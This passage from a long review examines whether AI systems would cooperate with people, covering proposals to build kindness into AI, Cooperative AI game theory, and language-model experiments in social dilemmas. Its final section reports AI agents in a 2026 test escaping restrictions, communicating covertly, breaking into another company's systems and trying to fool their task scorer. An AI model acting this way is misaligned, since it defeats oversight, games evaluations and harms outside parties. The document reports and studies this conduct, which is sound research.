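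However, that is only weak evidence about slight kindness. An agent that put a billionth of its weight on human welfare would behave almost exactly like an indifferent one in any ordinary test, because helping people in those tests would require a much larger relative sacrifice of its other goals. Christiano's hypothesis is therefore very hard to check before an AI is powerful enough for the answer to matter.

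### Building kindness in

Designers could also try to build concern for others into AI deliberately. Byrnes studies how the human brain produces such concern. On his account, much of the brain learns from experience, while older regions such as the hypothalamus supply the rewards that guide this learning. He attributes compassion and the wish for approval to innate circuits in those regions. He expects an AI rewarded only for completing tasks to be ruthless, because it would have nothing similar. He wants researchers to work out how the human circuits operate so that designers can build something like them into an AI's rewards.

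The older brain regions don't process ideas, so it is unclear how the thought of a friend in pain could trigger them. Byrnes proposed in 2024 that thinking about another person's feeling briefly produces a faint version of it in oneself, and that circuits in those regions respond to this signal. Yudkowsky and Soares describe much the same mechanism but stress that AI doesn't get it automatically, while Byrnes hopes that engineers could supply a substitute.

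But a faithful copy might be dangerous. Byrnes himself says the circuit that makes people feel bad about a friend's suffering can make them enjoy an enemy's. Human sympathy also tends to weaken as other creatures become less like us, from apes to chickens to insects. An AI with the same instinct might sympathise mainly with other AI systems. Designers would need to understand the circuits well enough to keep the compassion without its limits.

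Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that people won't be able to keep a much more intelligent AI submissive, so they should give it "maternal instincts". He said a mother with her baby is the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. BetaKit reports in *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother* that he later told an audience in Toronto that AI should care more about people than about itself. He called the idea "the best I can do here, so far".

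Hinton is asking for far more kindness than Christiano thinks necessary. An AI that cared more about people than about itself would give their interests a weight above 1 relative to its own, which would be enough for it to cooperate even in the prisoner's dilemma. But *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) notes that the proposal is theoretical and that researchers have no reliable method for making a superintelligence put human safety first.

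The comparison also leaves out why mothers care. Kin selection favoured mothers who looked after their own young. Babies can influence their mothers by crying because evolution prepared mothers to respond. A maternal AI would need some substitute for that history. Mothers also put their own children first, and an AI that protected its users as a bear protects her cubs could be very dangerous to everyone else.

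Another critic, Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, thinks people should form cooperative relationships with AI instead of imposing human values on it, according to Inc. Russia. This may be the better approach while people and AI need each other, but it leaves unclear what would protect people afterwards. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who appeared on a panel with Hinton in 2026, objected to "doomerism" in general and described AI as a powerful tool that people can use well or badly. A tool needs no instincts, but the recent break-outs make it harder to assume that AI will remain one.

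Even a successful design might not last, because an AI could change itself. Hinton expects most AIs that care about people to keep that instinct, since they wouldn't want people to die, the Greek news site Madata reported. Omohundro's argument about drives supports this view, because an agent that wants people to live has reason to preserve that desire. Soares worries that training could leave an AI with several conflicting goals. For example, an AI that felt concern only for people it could see on camera might notice the inconsistency and either extend its concern to everyone or discard it as a mistake. Hinton's argument therefore works only if concern for people is already one of the AI's firmest goals.

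### Concern of the wrong kind

An AI could care about people and still treat them terribly. As illustrations rather than predictions, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that devotes a small share of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish without safeguards, until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might enforce the values of the 2020s for thousands of years. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them.

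An AI that cared about people could also change them. Many people who love nature would still rid it of the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI might similarly want to improve humans. In his reply to Christiano, Soares said he wouldn't count an AI as sparing humanity if it replaced people with an "optimized" imitation.

This weakens the argument that a slightly kind AI would spare humans because doing so takes few resources. Suppose an AI values ordinary humans at 1 and altered humans at 2, and both need the same sunlight. It will alter them however plentiful sunlight is, because leaving people as they are means giving up the altered version it would prefer. Strong concern could be worse than slight concern, since an AI that cared a great deal would have more reason to interfere.

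Christiano thinks this makes kindness sound stranger than it is. He argued that someone who wants to help others normally tries something else if they hate the proposed help, and that an AI wouldn't need a complete theory of human values to notice that people don't want to die. Soares replied that people might agree to each of many small changes and end up with a result they would have rejected at the start. He still moved a little towards Christiano's view during the exchange, and said there was at least a one in 1,000 chance that a misaligned AI would keep people alive but change them.

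The safest kind of concern would be for what people themselves want, including their wish to make their own decisions. Even then, the AI would have to stop them from building a dangerous rival. A commenter on Soares's post argued that the AI wouldn't need to kill anyone to do this, because assigning several AI guards to every human would take few resources compared with keeping the humans alive. People would survive under this arrangement, but they would be guarded permanently.

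## What the Cooperative AI research programme says about zero-sum assumptions

Researchers in Cooperative AI mostly take agents' goals as given, rather than trying to make an AI kind by changing what it wants. They ask how agents with different goals can reach outcomes that are better for all of them. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out the programme and argued that AI researchers had put too much of their effort into games in which nobody can cooperate.

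### Why AI researchers studied zero-sum games

Many of the field's best-known successes came in chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft II, which are all zero-sum. Such games are convenient to study because if both players choose the strategy that does best against the worst their opponent could do, they reach a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the same caution may not lead to an equilibrium. But a program that plays only zero-sum games never gets a chance to learn cooperation.

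To measure this habit, Dafoe and colleagues sorted research on interacting agents by keyword and counted citations. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, about 10–15% of citations to such research went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other research on multi-agent systems. The complaint fits the game-playing programs of the 2010s better than today's language models, which learn mainly from human text and from rewards for completing tasks.

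Dafoe and colleagues also argue that pure conflict is rare among possible games. If two players each have two options and rank the four outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and the players have some common interest in the vast majority. With three players, pure conflict almost disappears, because two of them can usually gain by working together, even if only against the third.

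This is a count of mathematical possibilities, so it is little evidence of how often each game occurs. The adversarial arguments about AI also include specific reasons for their payoffs, and listing other possible payoffs doesn't refute those reasons. The games with some common interest include the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, so the count is no evidence against expecting a relationship to be hostile.

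*Cooperative AI*, a 2021 comment in *Nature* and the sequel to this paper, bears more directly on AI risk. Dafoe and his colleagues think cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, according to a 2021 summary by the Cheriton School of Computer Science, where one of them works. This contradicts Hall and Waser, who expected sufficiently intelligent systems to cooperate because cooperation is useful.

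### Measuring how opposed two players are

The computer scientist Adam Kalai and the game theorist Ehud Kalai found a simple way to separate the shared interests in a game from the opposed ones. In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011), they split every outcome into two parts. If A gets *a* and B gets *b*, the shared part is the average of the two payoffs, and the opposed part is half the difference between them:

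*a* = (*a* + *b*)/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2

*b* = (*a* + *b*)/2 − (*a* − *b*)/2

The shared parts form a team game, in which both players always get the same payoff, and the opposed parts form a zero-sum game. Here is A's payoff in Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma, with the shared part first. B's payoff is the same except that the sign of the opposed part is reversed.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
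| **A cooperates** | 3 + 0 | 2.5 − 2.5 |
| **A defects** | 2.5 + 2.5 | 1 + 0 |

The shared part is highest, at 3, when both cooperate. In the opposed part, A wants a high number and B a low one, so both defect and the value is 0, which means neither player has an advantage. Kalai and Kalai add the highest shared value to the value of the opposed part, which gives 3 + 0 = 3 for each player. Without a binding agreement, both defect and get 1, so each loses 2 entirely because they can't commit to cooperating.

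We can roughly measure how zero-sum a game is by comparing how much the shared and opposed parts of its payoffs vary. In matching pennies, the shared part is 0 in every cell, so the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shared part runs from 1 to 3 and the opposed part from −2.5 to 2.5, so the players can gain a lot by cooperating and even more at each other's expense.

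When one player is stronger, the opposed part also determines who pays whom. In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first seller makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1, and they divide the customers equally if they choose the same place. Each prefers the beach whatever the other does, so they earn $300 and $100. They could earn $680 in total, an average of $340 each, if the second seller went to the airport. The first seller's advantage in the opposed game is worth $100, which the solution adds to the first seller's $340 and subtracts from the second's, giving them $440 and $240. To reach these amounts, the first seller keeps the beach and pays the second $160 to go to the airport.

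The same calculation applies to war between humans and AI. Salib and Goldstein's payoffs can be changed so that the AI would win any war it started, even if humans attacked too, leaving humans with nothing and itself with 5,000. Peace still gives each side 3,000, which is the best shared result. The opposed game is worth −2,500 to humans, half the 5,000 lead that the AI can secure by attacking. The solution therefore gives humans 500 and the AI 5,500. Peace on these terms is better for both sides than war, so the relation isn't zero-sum, but humans get a twelfth of the total.

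This solution proposes a fair agreement rather than predicting what players will do. The stag hunt with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 also has a solution of 3 each, although cooperation is much easier to sustain there than in the prisoner's dilemma. Kalai and Kalai assume that players can make binding agreements and pay each other, and that they care only about their average payoff. They also measure payoffs in money, so adding them up is meaningful. Nobody knows how to put human survival and an AI's goals on one scale, and multiplying one side's payoffs by ten would change both the cooperative and competitive parts of the game.

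*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) extends the theory to some games in which players have private information, as long as they can check the facts once the game is over. This works for a disagreement about next week's weather, but it would work less well for an AI that claims it could win a war, because keeping the peace would leave the claim untested.

### Four capacities for cooperation

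Dafoe and colleagues name four things that help agents cooperate: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Each solves a different problem, so which of them would help humans and AI cooperate depends on which problem they face.

Understanding other agents means being able to predict what they will do, or knowing the beliefs and preferences behind it. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate this with two researchers, Row and Column, choosing between problems C and D. Column prefers C whatever Row does. Row is happy with either problem but wants them both to work on the same one. Row gets 1 if they choose the same problem, 0 for working alone on D and −0.1 for working alone on C. Row should therefore choose C only if the chance that Column will do so is above about 52%. If Row doesn't know what Column wants, Row may choose D and both lose out. Similarly, better tools for reading an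 AI's goals could prevent a war with an AI that preferred peace.

In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, understanding doesn't help, because each player already knows that the other gains by defecting. Understanding can even do harm, since players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may cooperate only because they are unsure when it will end. Dafoe and colleagues also cite experiments in which people gave more to a common pool when they had to decide quickly.

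Communication can help in a stag hunt, where the obstacle is a lack of trust. In the version that Dafoe and colleagues use, a player who hunts hare gets 0 whatever the other player does. A player who plans to hunt hare therefore gains nothing by lying about it, so a promise to hunt stag is believable.

Promises are less informative in the stag hunt that arises when humans and AI depend heavily on each other's work. Under the earlier payoffs for deep integration, an AI that plans to attack gets 3,000 if humans stay peaceful and 500 if they attack too. A hostile AI would therefore promise peace as readily as a friendly one. Humans would need evidence that a hostile AI could not easily fake, such as a sacrifice that only makes sense for an AI that intends to keep the peace.

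Players in the prisoner's dilemma have no way to commit to cooperating. If A could bind itself to cooperate if and only if B does, B would get 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so B would cooperate. An unconditional promise to cooperate would be useless, since B could then defect and get 5. Conditional commitments are harder to make than unconditional ones because they tie an agent to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. People usually make them jointly, through contracts. Dafoe and colleagues also mention reputation, trusted third parties and secure hardware as ways to make commitments believable.

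Institutions are the rules and norms that shape the game. Salib and Goldstein's proposal relies on one, because courts that enforce contracts change what each side gains by cheating. In his University College London thesis, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) tested a simple artificial institution, a "planning agent" that watched learning programs play social dilemmas and gave them extra rewards or punishments. It chose these by predicting how they would affect what the players learned next. Players that would otherwise have learned to defect learned to cooperate.

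After 4,000 rounds of training, Baumann switched the planning agent off. Cooperation survived in some games and needed continued intervention in others, although the rewards required shrank over time. This roughly matches theory. Once two players trust each other in a stag hunt, neither gains by defecting, so they no longer need the institution. In a single prisoner's dilemma, the temptation to defect returns as soon as the rewards stop. If humans and AI faced that kind of dilemma, the institution would have to be permanent and strong enough to reward or punish both sides.

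### Aggression that nobody rewarded

In a payoff table, cooperating and defecting are single moves, but real agents have to learn how to do either, which may be difficult. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind studied this in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), using two simple video games. In each game, two programs learned by trial and error to increase their own rewards. Each program treated the other as part of the environment and didn't reason about what the other was learning.

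In the game Gathering, players collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a while. Players can also fire a beam that removes a rival for a set time after two hits. Firing earns no points and is useful only because it leaves the shooter alone with the apples. After 40 million steps of training, players fired often when apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, and were less aggressive when apples were plentiful.

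This result supports part of Omohundro's argument. The programs had no goal of harming anyone, but learned to do so because it got them more of a scarce resource. The result also supports the reply that conflict depends on circumstances, since the same kind of program was more peaceful when there was enough for both.

In the game Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey. When one touches the prey, every wolf nearby gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for doing so was larger. They cooperated either by meeting first and hunting as a pair, or by having one find the prey and wait for the other.

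Leibo and colleagues then worked out these games' payoff tables by matching players trained in peaceful conditions and players trained in hostile ones against each other and averaging the scores. When Gathering was a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. Wolfpack could be a prisoner's dilemma, chicken or a stag hunt, depending on the settings.

Yet larger neural networks had opposite effects in the two games. They made players more aggressive in Gathering, because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and more cooperative in Wolfpack, because hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. These networks were tiny by current standards, so the results don't support precise conclusions about advanced AI. But they are a counterexample to two simple predictions, that more capable agents will be more cooperative and that they will be more hostile.

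Players who gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both of these video games. This is surprising because caring more about the future gives players more reason to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Gathering, it happened because attacking a rival takes time now but brings more apples later. A patient AI would have a similar reason for conquest if the winner of a war kept benefiting from what it took.

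### Learners that shape each other

Ordinary learning programs often fail to learn to cooperate, even when cooperation would benefit them. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, traced this to "naive" learning. A naive learner changes its strategy in whatever direction would have improved its own score, treating the other player's strategy as fixed and ignoring how its own behaviour affects what the other player learns. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners that start with random strategies usually end up defecting.

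Their method, called LOLA, adds one step of foresight. Let *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ be the two players' strategies, and *V*₁ the first player's expected total payoff. A naive learner tries to increase *V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂). A LOLA learner tries to increase

*V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂ + Δ*θ*₂),

where Δ*θ*₂ is the change it expects the other player to make next. That change depends partly on *θ*₁, so the learner can pick a strategy that teaches its opponent to behave better. For example, it may discover that punishing defection makes the other player learn to cooperate.

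Foerster and colleagues compared LOLA learners with naive learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that pays −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 0 to the defector and −3 to the cooperator when only one defects. Players remembered the previous round, and each round counted 96% as much as the one before. The threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation under these payoffs whenever that weight is at least one half, so the incentives were already sufficient for cooperation. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA learners played tit-for-tat with 81% probability and averaged −1.06 per round. Naive learners played it with 20.8% probability and averaged −1.98, close to the payoff for constant mutual defection.

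In matching pennies, LOLA learners settled on showing heads half the time, which is the game's only equilibrium. Cooperation could not benefit both players because the game is zero-sum. The same selfish learning rule that led to cooperation in the other game therefore led to pure competition here.

The researchers also used a more complicated task, the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player pick up coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. If both players take coins of either colour, they average zero. Naive learners ignored the colours. LOLA learners picked their own colour about 80% of the time when they could read each other's strategies directly, but only about 60% when they had to infer them from behaviour. Anyone dealing with people would also have to infer their strategies from behaviour.

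LOLA doesn't require concern for the other player, as *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) also stresses. This makes the result more relevant to a misaligned AI than it would be if the learners cared about each other. But selfish shaping can also lead to unequal outcomes, as the scores in a later test show. The first number in each cell is the row player's score.

| | Naive learner | LOLA learner |
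|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| **LOLA learner** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

Both players gain when one of them switches to LOLA, but the one that switches gains more. An AI that could predict how people learn, while people couldn't predict how it learned, might steer them towards cooperation that mostly benefited the AI. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that others might exploit LOLA learners. A learner that looked two steps ahead gained nothing by trying to do so, but the researchers left open whether other methods would succeed.

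Later research addressed LOLA's assumption that its opponent is naive, which is false when both players use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the result as "arrogant" behaviour, since each player expects to shape the other without adapting itself. COLA corrects this by making each learner's assumptions about the other consistent with how the other actually learns. *LOQA* (2024) reviews several such fixes, including one that mixes LOLA with a more stable method, and adds a version for opponents that learn by estimating the value of each action.

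All these learners meet repeatedly, and none can permanently remove another. The experiments show that selfish AI systems can learn reciprocity under these conditions. They don't cover an AI whose gain from a single attack might outweigh anything it could get from later rounds.

### When human and AI share one payoff

Some researchers avoid the conflict by giving both players the same goal. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also known as an assistance game, a person and a machine always receive the same payoff, but at first only the person knows what produces it. The machine has to learn this by watching, asking or accepting correction, and the person has a reason to teach it well.

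Suppose a machine is 60% sure that its user wants an early flight. The right booking is worth 1 to both of them, the wrong one is worth −1, and asking takes time worth 0.1. If the machine guesses, its expected payoff is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it asks, its payoff is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Asking therefore serves the machine's own interest, which is the same as the user's. Russell's machines that accept being switched off work on the same principle.

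In Kalai and Kalai's terms, the opposed part of such a game is zero in every cell. This makes it the opposite of a zero-sum game, and just as much a special case. The model assumes that designers have already made the machine want what the person wants, even though it doesn't yet know what that is. It therefore describes what designers should aim for, not how a misaligned AI would behave if they failed. It also covers only one person. Two machines that each serve their own user perfectly can still end up in a prisoner's dilemma if their users' interests conflict.

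Dafoe and colleagues distinguish Cooperative AI from AI alignment. They call alignment a "vertical" problem, in which a machine should serve a person whose wishes take priority, while Cooperative AI concerns "horizontal" problems between parties whose preferences all count. If alignment fails, they expect alignment researchers to turn to methods of control, which are also not the main focus of Cooperative AI. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to bargain with a misaligned AI as if it were another party with its own interests therefore extends the programme beyond its original purpose.

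### When cooperation is the danger

More cooperation isn't always better for everyone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts failures among AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination can occur even if all the agents want the same thing, as when two drivers swerve to the same side. Conflict arises when their goals differ and they fail to reach a deal they would all prefer. In collusion, the agents cooperate at the expense of others.

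Collusion complicates the argument that pure conflict is rare. Suppose three players divide 3 units by majority vote. The game is zero-sum for the group because the total is always 3, but any two players can agree to take 1.5 each and leave the third with nothing. Dafoe and colleagues are right that adding a third player creates an opportunity to cooperate, but if two of the players are AI systems and the third is humanity, people should fear that cooperation. Kalai and Kalai's solution doesn't help because it covers only two players. On a smaller scale, economists already worry that pricing programs could learn to keep prices high without communicating.

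The skills that let agents cooperate can also help them threaten and deceive. An agent that understands others can find their weaknesses, and one that knows how to appear honest can lie more convincingly. The clearest example is the ability to make binding commitments. In Dafoe and colleagues' game of chicken, each driver gets 1 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. A driver who can commit to going straight forces the other to swerve, and gains 0.5 at the other's expense. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same ability lets both players gain.

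Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless expect large and widely shared improvements in cooperative skill to do more good than harm. They argue that gains from cooperation add up, while gains in the ability to coerce tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both improve remain evenly matched. They also note that evolution and human history have both produced ever larger cooperative groups. But they accept that competition between groups probably drove this growth, a difficulty that Bowles's account of altruism also raises.

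The argument also depends on the improvements being widely shared. If AI systems became much better than people at making threats, reading intentions and forming alliances, people would have no matching gains to offset the AI systems' advantage in coercion. Dafoe and colleagues suggest favouring skills that are more useful for cooperation than for coercion. Candidates include contracts that need everyone's consent, which nobody can use to impose a threat, and tools that help agents prove they are telling the truth.

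The programme gives good reason to treat pure conflict between humans and AI as a special case that needs its own argument. But it doesn't justify assuming cooperation by default, because its founders think agents with much to gain from cooperating will often fail to do so unless someone builds the means to cooperate.

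## How AI agents have behaved in social dilemmas and in groups

Since 2023, researchers have used games like these to test how readily large language models cooperate. They describe a game in words, ask the model for a move, add the result to the text and ask for the next move. Many models cooperate more than purely selfish players would, but how much they cooperate varies widely with the model, the partner and the wording. Outside these games, AI agents have cooperated closely with one another in ways that harmed people.

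### Ten rounds with one partner

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play one another in 1,224 ten-round games. These ranged from games in which both players wanted the same outcome to games in which their interests conflicted. The researchers labelled the two options F and J to avoid hinting at the right choice. The models did best when both players wanted the same outcome, but they also scored well in the 63 games from the prisoner's dilemma family.

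GPT-4 scored well in the prisoner's dilemma mostly by defecting. Against a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 never went back to cooperating. This could equally be permanent retaliation or exploitation, because the program kept cooperating whatever GPT-4 did. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the program would defect only once, it defected in all ten rounds, which fits exploitation better. When they told it instead that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again in round 3.

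Those models are now several generations old. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 newer models, 38 games and 545,691 written explanations of the models' moves. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 56.8% and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. GPT-5 Nano is a small, cheap model, so these figures don't compare the three companies' best systems. Across all 25 models, though, a model's developer helped predict how much it would cooperate.

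The last round is the most revealing because no later round can reward cooperation or punish defection. The models knew how long the game would be, and selfish players who know this should defect from the start. GPT-5 Nano did roughly that. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. Other models cooperated to the end. With Axelrod's payoffs, cooperating in the last round makes sense only for a player that values a cooperative partner's payoff at least two-thirds as highly as its own. The models that did so may have acted on something like that concern or followed a habit of cooperating picked up in training, and their moves fit both explanations.

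Current models also adjust to their partner. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 in a repeated game. The models cooperated about 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. They also cooperated more with partners who had a good reputation (about 62%) than with those who had a bad one (42%), but the emotions a partner displayed made no overall difference. Reputation had the most influence early on, and the partner's actual play mattered more as the game continued. Extortion works only if the victim gives in, and these models mostly didn't, unlike many of the human volunteers in the earlier laboratory experiments.

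### Coordination and human partners

Two players can also fail when neither wants to cheat. In the game economists call the battle of the sexes, a couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. Suppose going together is worth 10 to the person who gets their choice and 7 to the other, and going separately is worth nothing. People often settle on taking turns, which gives each an average of 8.5.

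GPT-4 failed to match a program that alternated between the two options, even though it could predict the program's next move when asked. Asking it to predict that move before each choice improved its play. The published version of the study, *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), added games against human players, and the same technique led to better scores and more successful coordination with them.

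*FAIRGAME* (2025) reports that later models varied in how well they coordinated in repeated games. Claude 3.5 came close to perfect coordination by the final rounds and GPT-4o did moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Such failures are encouraging in one respect, because better prediction of a partner's moves can reduce them without changing the model's goals. Better prediction would do little for a model that already predicts its partner's moves perfectly and defects anyway.

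### Shared resources

Larger groups face a harder problem, since each member can take a little more and leave the others to hold back. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource and decide each month how much to harvest. For example, five agents might share a lake of 100 fish, where whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to 100. If each takes 10 a month, they can continue indefinitely. If each takes 12, they leave 40, which grow to 80. The next month they leave 20, which grow to 40, too few for everyone to take 12 in the third month.

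Only the largest and most powerful models of the time ever sustained the resource, and the best of them did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication between the agents was important to their success. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains that the agents may have failed because they could not foresee the long-term effects of their harvests. One version of the simulation therefore tells each agent how much everyone can take before the resource starts to shrink. If poor foresight was the cause, the collapses reflected bad planning more than greed, and results from 2024 are a weak guide to newer models that plan better.

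Each simulation used five copies of the same model. Copies are likely to reason alike, which should make it easier for them to agree on a rule. A fishery shared by different companies' models, or by models and people, might be harder to sustain.

### Cooperation over generations

Selection can also act on populations of language models. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) gave each agent 10 units of a resource and paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair could give units to the other, which received twice the amount given. The giver could see information about the recipient's reputation. After each game, the best-scoring half survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Because the recipient gains twice what the giver gives up, the simple condition for indirect reciprocity is that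 players know one another's reputation more than half of the time.

Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. The same rules and selection for high scores led to opposite results depending on the model. These results don't support claims that competition will make AI either selfish or kind.

Selection may not have caused the changes. When a model writes a new strategy from old advice, the strategy may become more or less cooperative regardless of which agents survived, as Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this by adding a comparison group without selection. It also keeps the market's rules from the agents, whereas Vallinder and Hughes told theirs that only the best half would survive, so those agents could plan for selection.

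Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in evolutionary tournaments, extending Axelrod's approach. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using the Moran process, a standard model of selection. At each step, one individual reproduces, with better chances if its payoff is higher, and its offspring replaces another individual. The study found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. It extends an earlier study by other researchers, which used the same method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

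### When reasoning leads to free-riding

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this can make them less cooperative. The usual test is a public goods game. Suppose four players have 10 points each and can put any number of them into a common pot, which the organisers double and divide equally. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 20. But a player who keeps all 10 points while the other three contribute everything still gets 15 from the pot, for a total of 25. Players get back only half of each point they contribute, so the selfish choice is to contribute nothing.

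*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that models with explicit reasoning could cooperate less than models without it. This resembles the experiments in which people gave more to a common pool when they had to decide quickly.

Results from 2026 make it harder to conclude that better reasoning makes models selfish. The models that cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners were reasoning models. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 both explained their moves. GPT-5 Nano argued that defection was the dominant strategy, the one with the highest payoff whatever the other player does. Claude Opus 4.6 kept cooperating even after a partner had defected. Reasoning probably helps a model find the move that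 suits its aim, so its effect on cooperation depends on that aim and on whether more rounds follow. That would explain why models free-ride in a game where contributing never raises their own payoff and reciprocate in a game where it does.

### What the games can show

A player in a repeated game may cooperate only to gain in later rounds. The dictator game removes this motive. One player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division, so a selfish player would keep everything. Akata and colleagues describe work from 2023 in which the economist John Horton had GPT-3 play the dictator. The prompt could make it more or less self-interested. People's generosity also varies with circumstances, but if one sentence of instruction can make a generous model selfish, the amount it gives partly reflects the instruction.

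The wording of the game has similar effects. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of this research, describes language models as surprisingly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma, but it describes GPT-3.5 as highly sensitive to context. In another example, GPT-4 returned to cooperating after a remark about mistakes.

*The Memory Curse* (2026) reports cooperation rates in four social dilemmas as researchers varied the number of past rounds in the prompt from 0 to 80. Without written reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, however many past rounds the prompt included. Llama 4 Scout behaved erratically in another of the four games.

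| Past rounds shown | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation (%)** | 100 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 99.3 | 0 | 5.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 66.6 |

The last figure is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 46.9 points, roughly what would result if the model cooperated almost always in two runs and hardly ever in the third. No theory of reciprocity predicts this pattern, which suggests that a single cooperation rate can reflect the test's format more than the model itself.

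Language models' training text also includes textbooks, articles and discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, and renaming the options doesn't hide the familiar payoffs. GPT-5 Nano's appeal to a dominant strategy shows that it recognised the structure. A model may therefore reproduce what people have written about the game, including the advice to cooperate, but act differently in a real conflict that nobody has labelled as one.

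Finally, the points are worth nothing to the model, and no player can win by permanently removing the other. The games give useful evidence that current models can sustain reciprocity and that none of them is bound to defect, but very little evidence about how an AI would act if it could gain something important by attacking.

### Agents that worked together against a company

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' cybersecurity skills when agents escaped their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that the models it offers to the public had been tampered with.

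OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 joined the attack. The three investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They relied heavily on AI systems to analyse the transcripts, and OpenAI could remove non-public details from their report, so the finer percentages below are rough.

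The agents could help one another a good deal. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they wanted the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. Any general way of fooling the scorer would help all of them. An AI classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it could assign an agent more than one motive.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
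| **Information about the scorer, or access to it** | 97 |
| **Solutions or records of earlier attempts** | 89 |
| **Shared infrastructure or credentials** | 66 |
| **Opportunistic exploration** | 44 |
| **Another agent's assignment** | 25 |
| **Resetting the software they were testing** | 25 |
| **Helping peers or the group, or reciprocity** | 21 |

This looks more like mutualism than altruism. But shared interests don't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because each could have left the research to others and used the results. Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding. Agents usually shared discoveries without asking for anything back, and explicit trades were rare. Some agents passed on what they had learned as their runs were ending.

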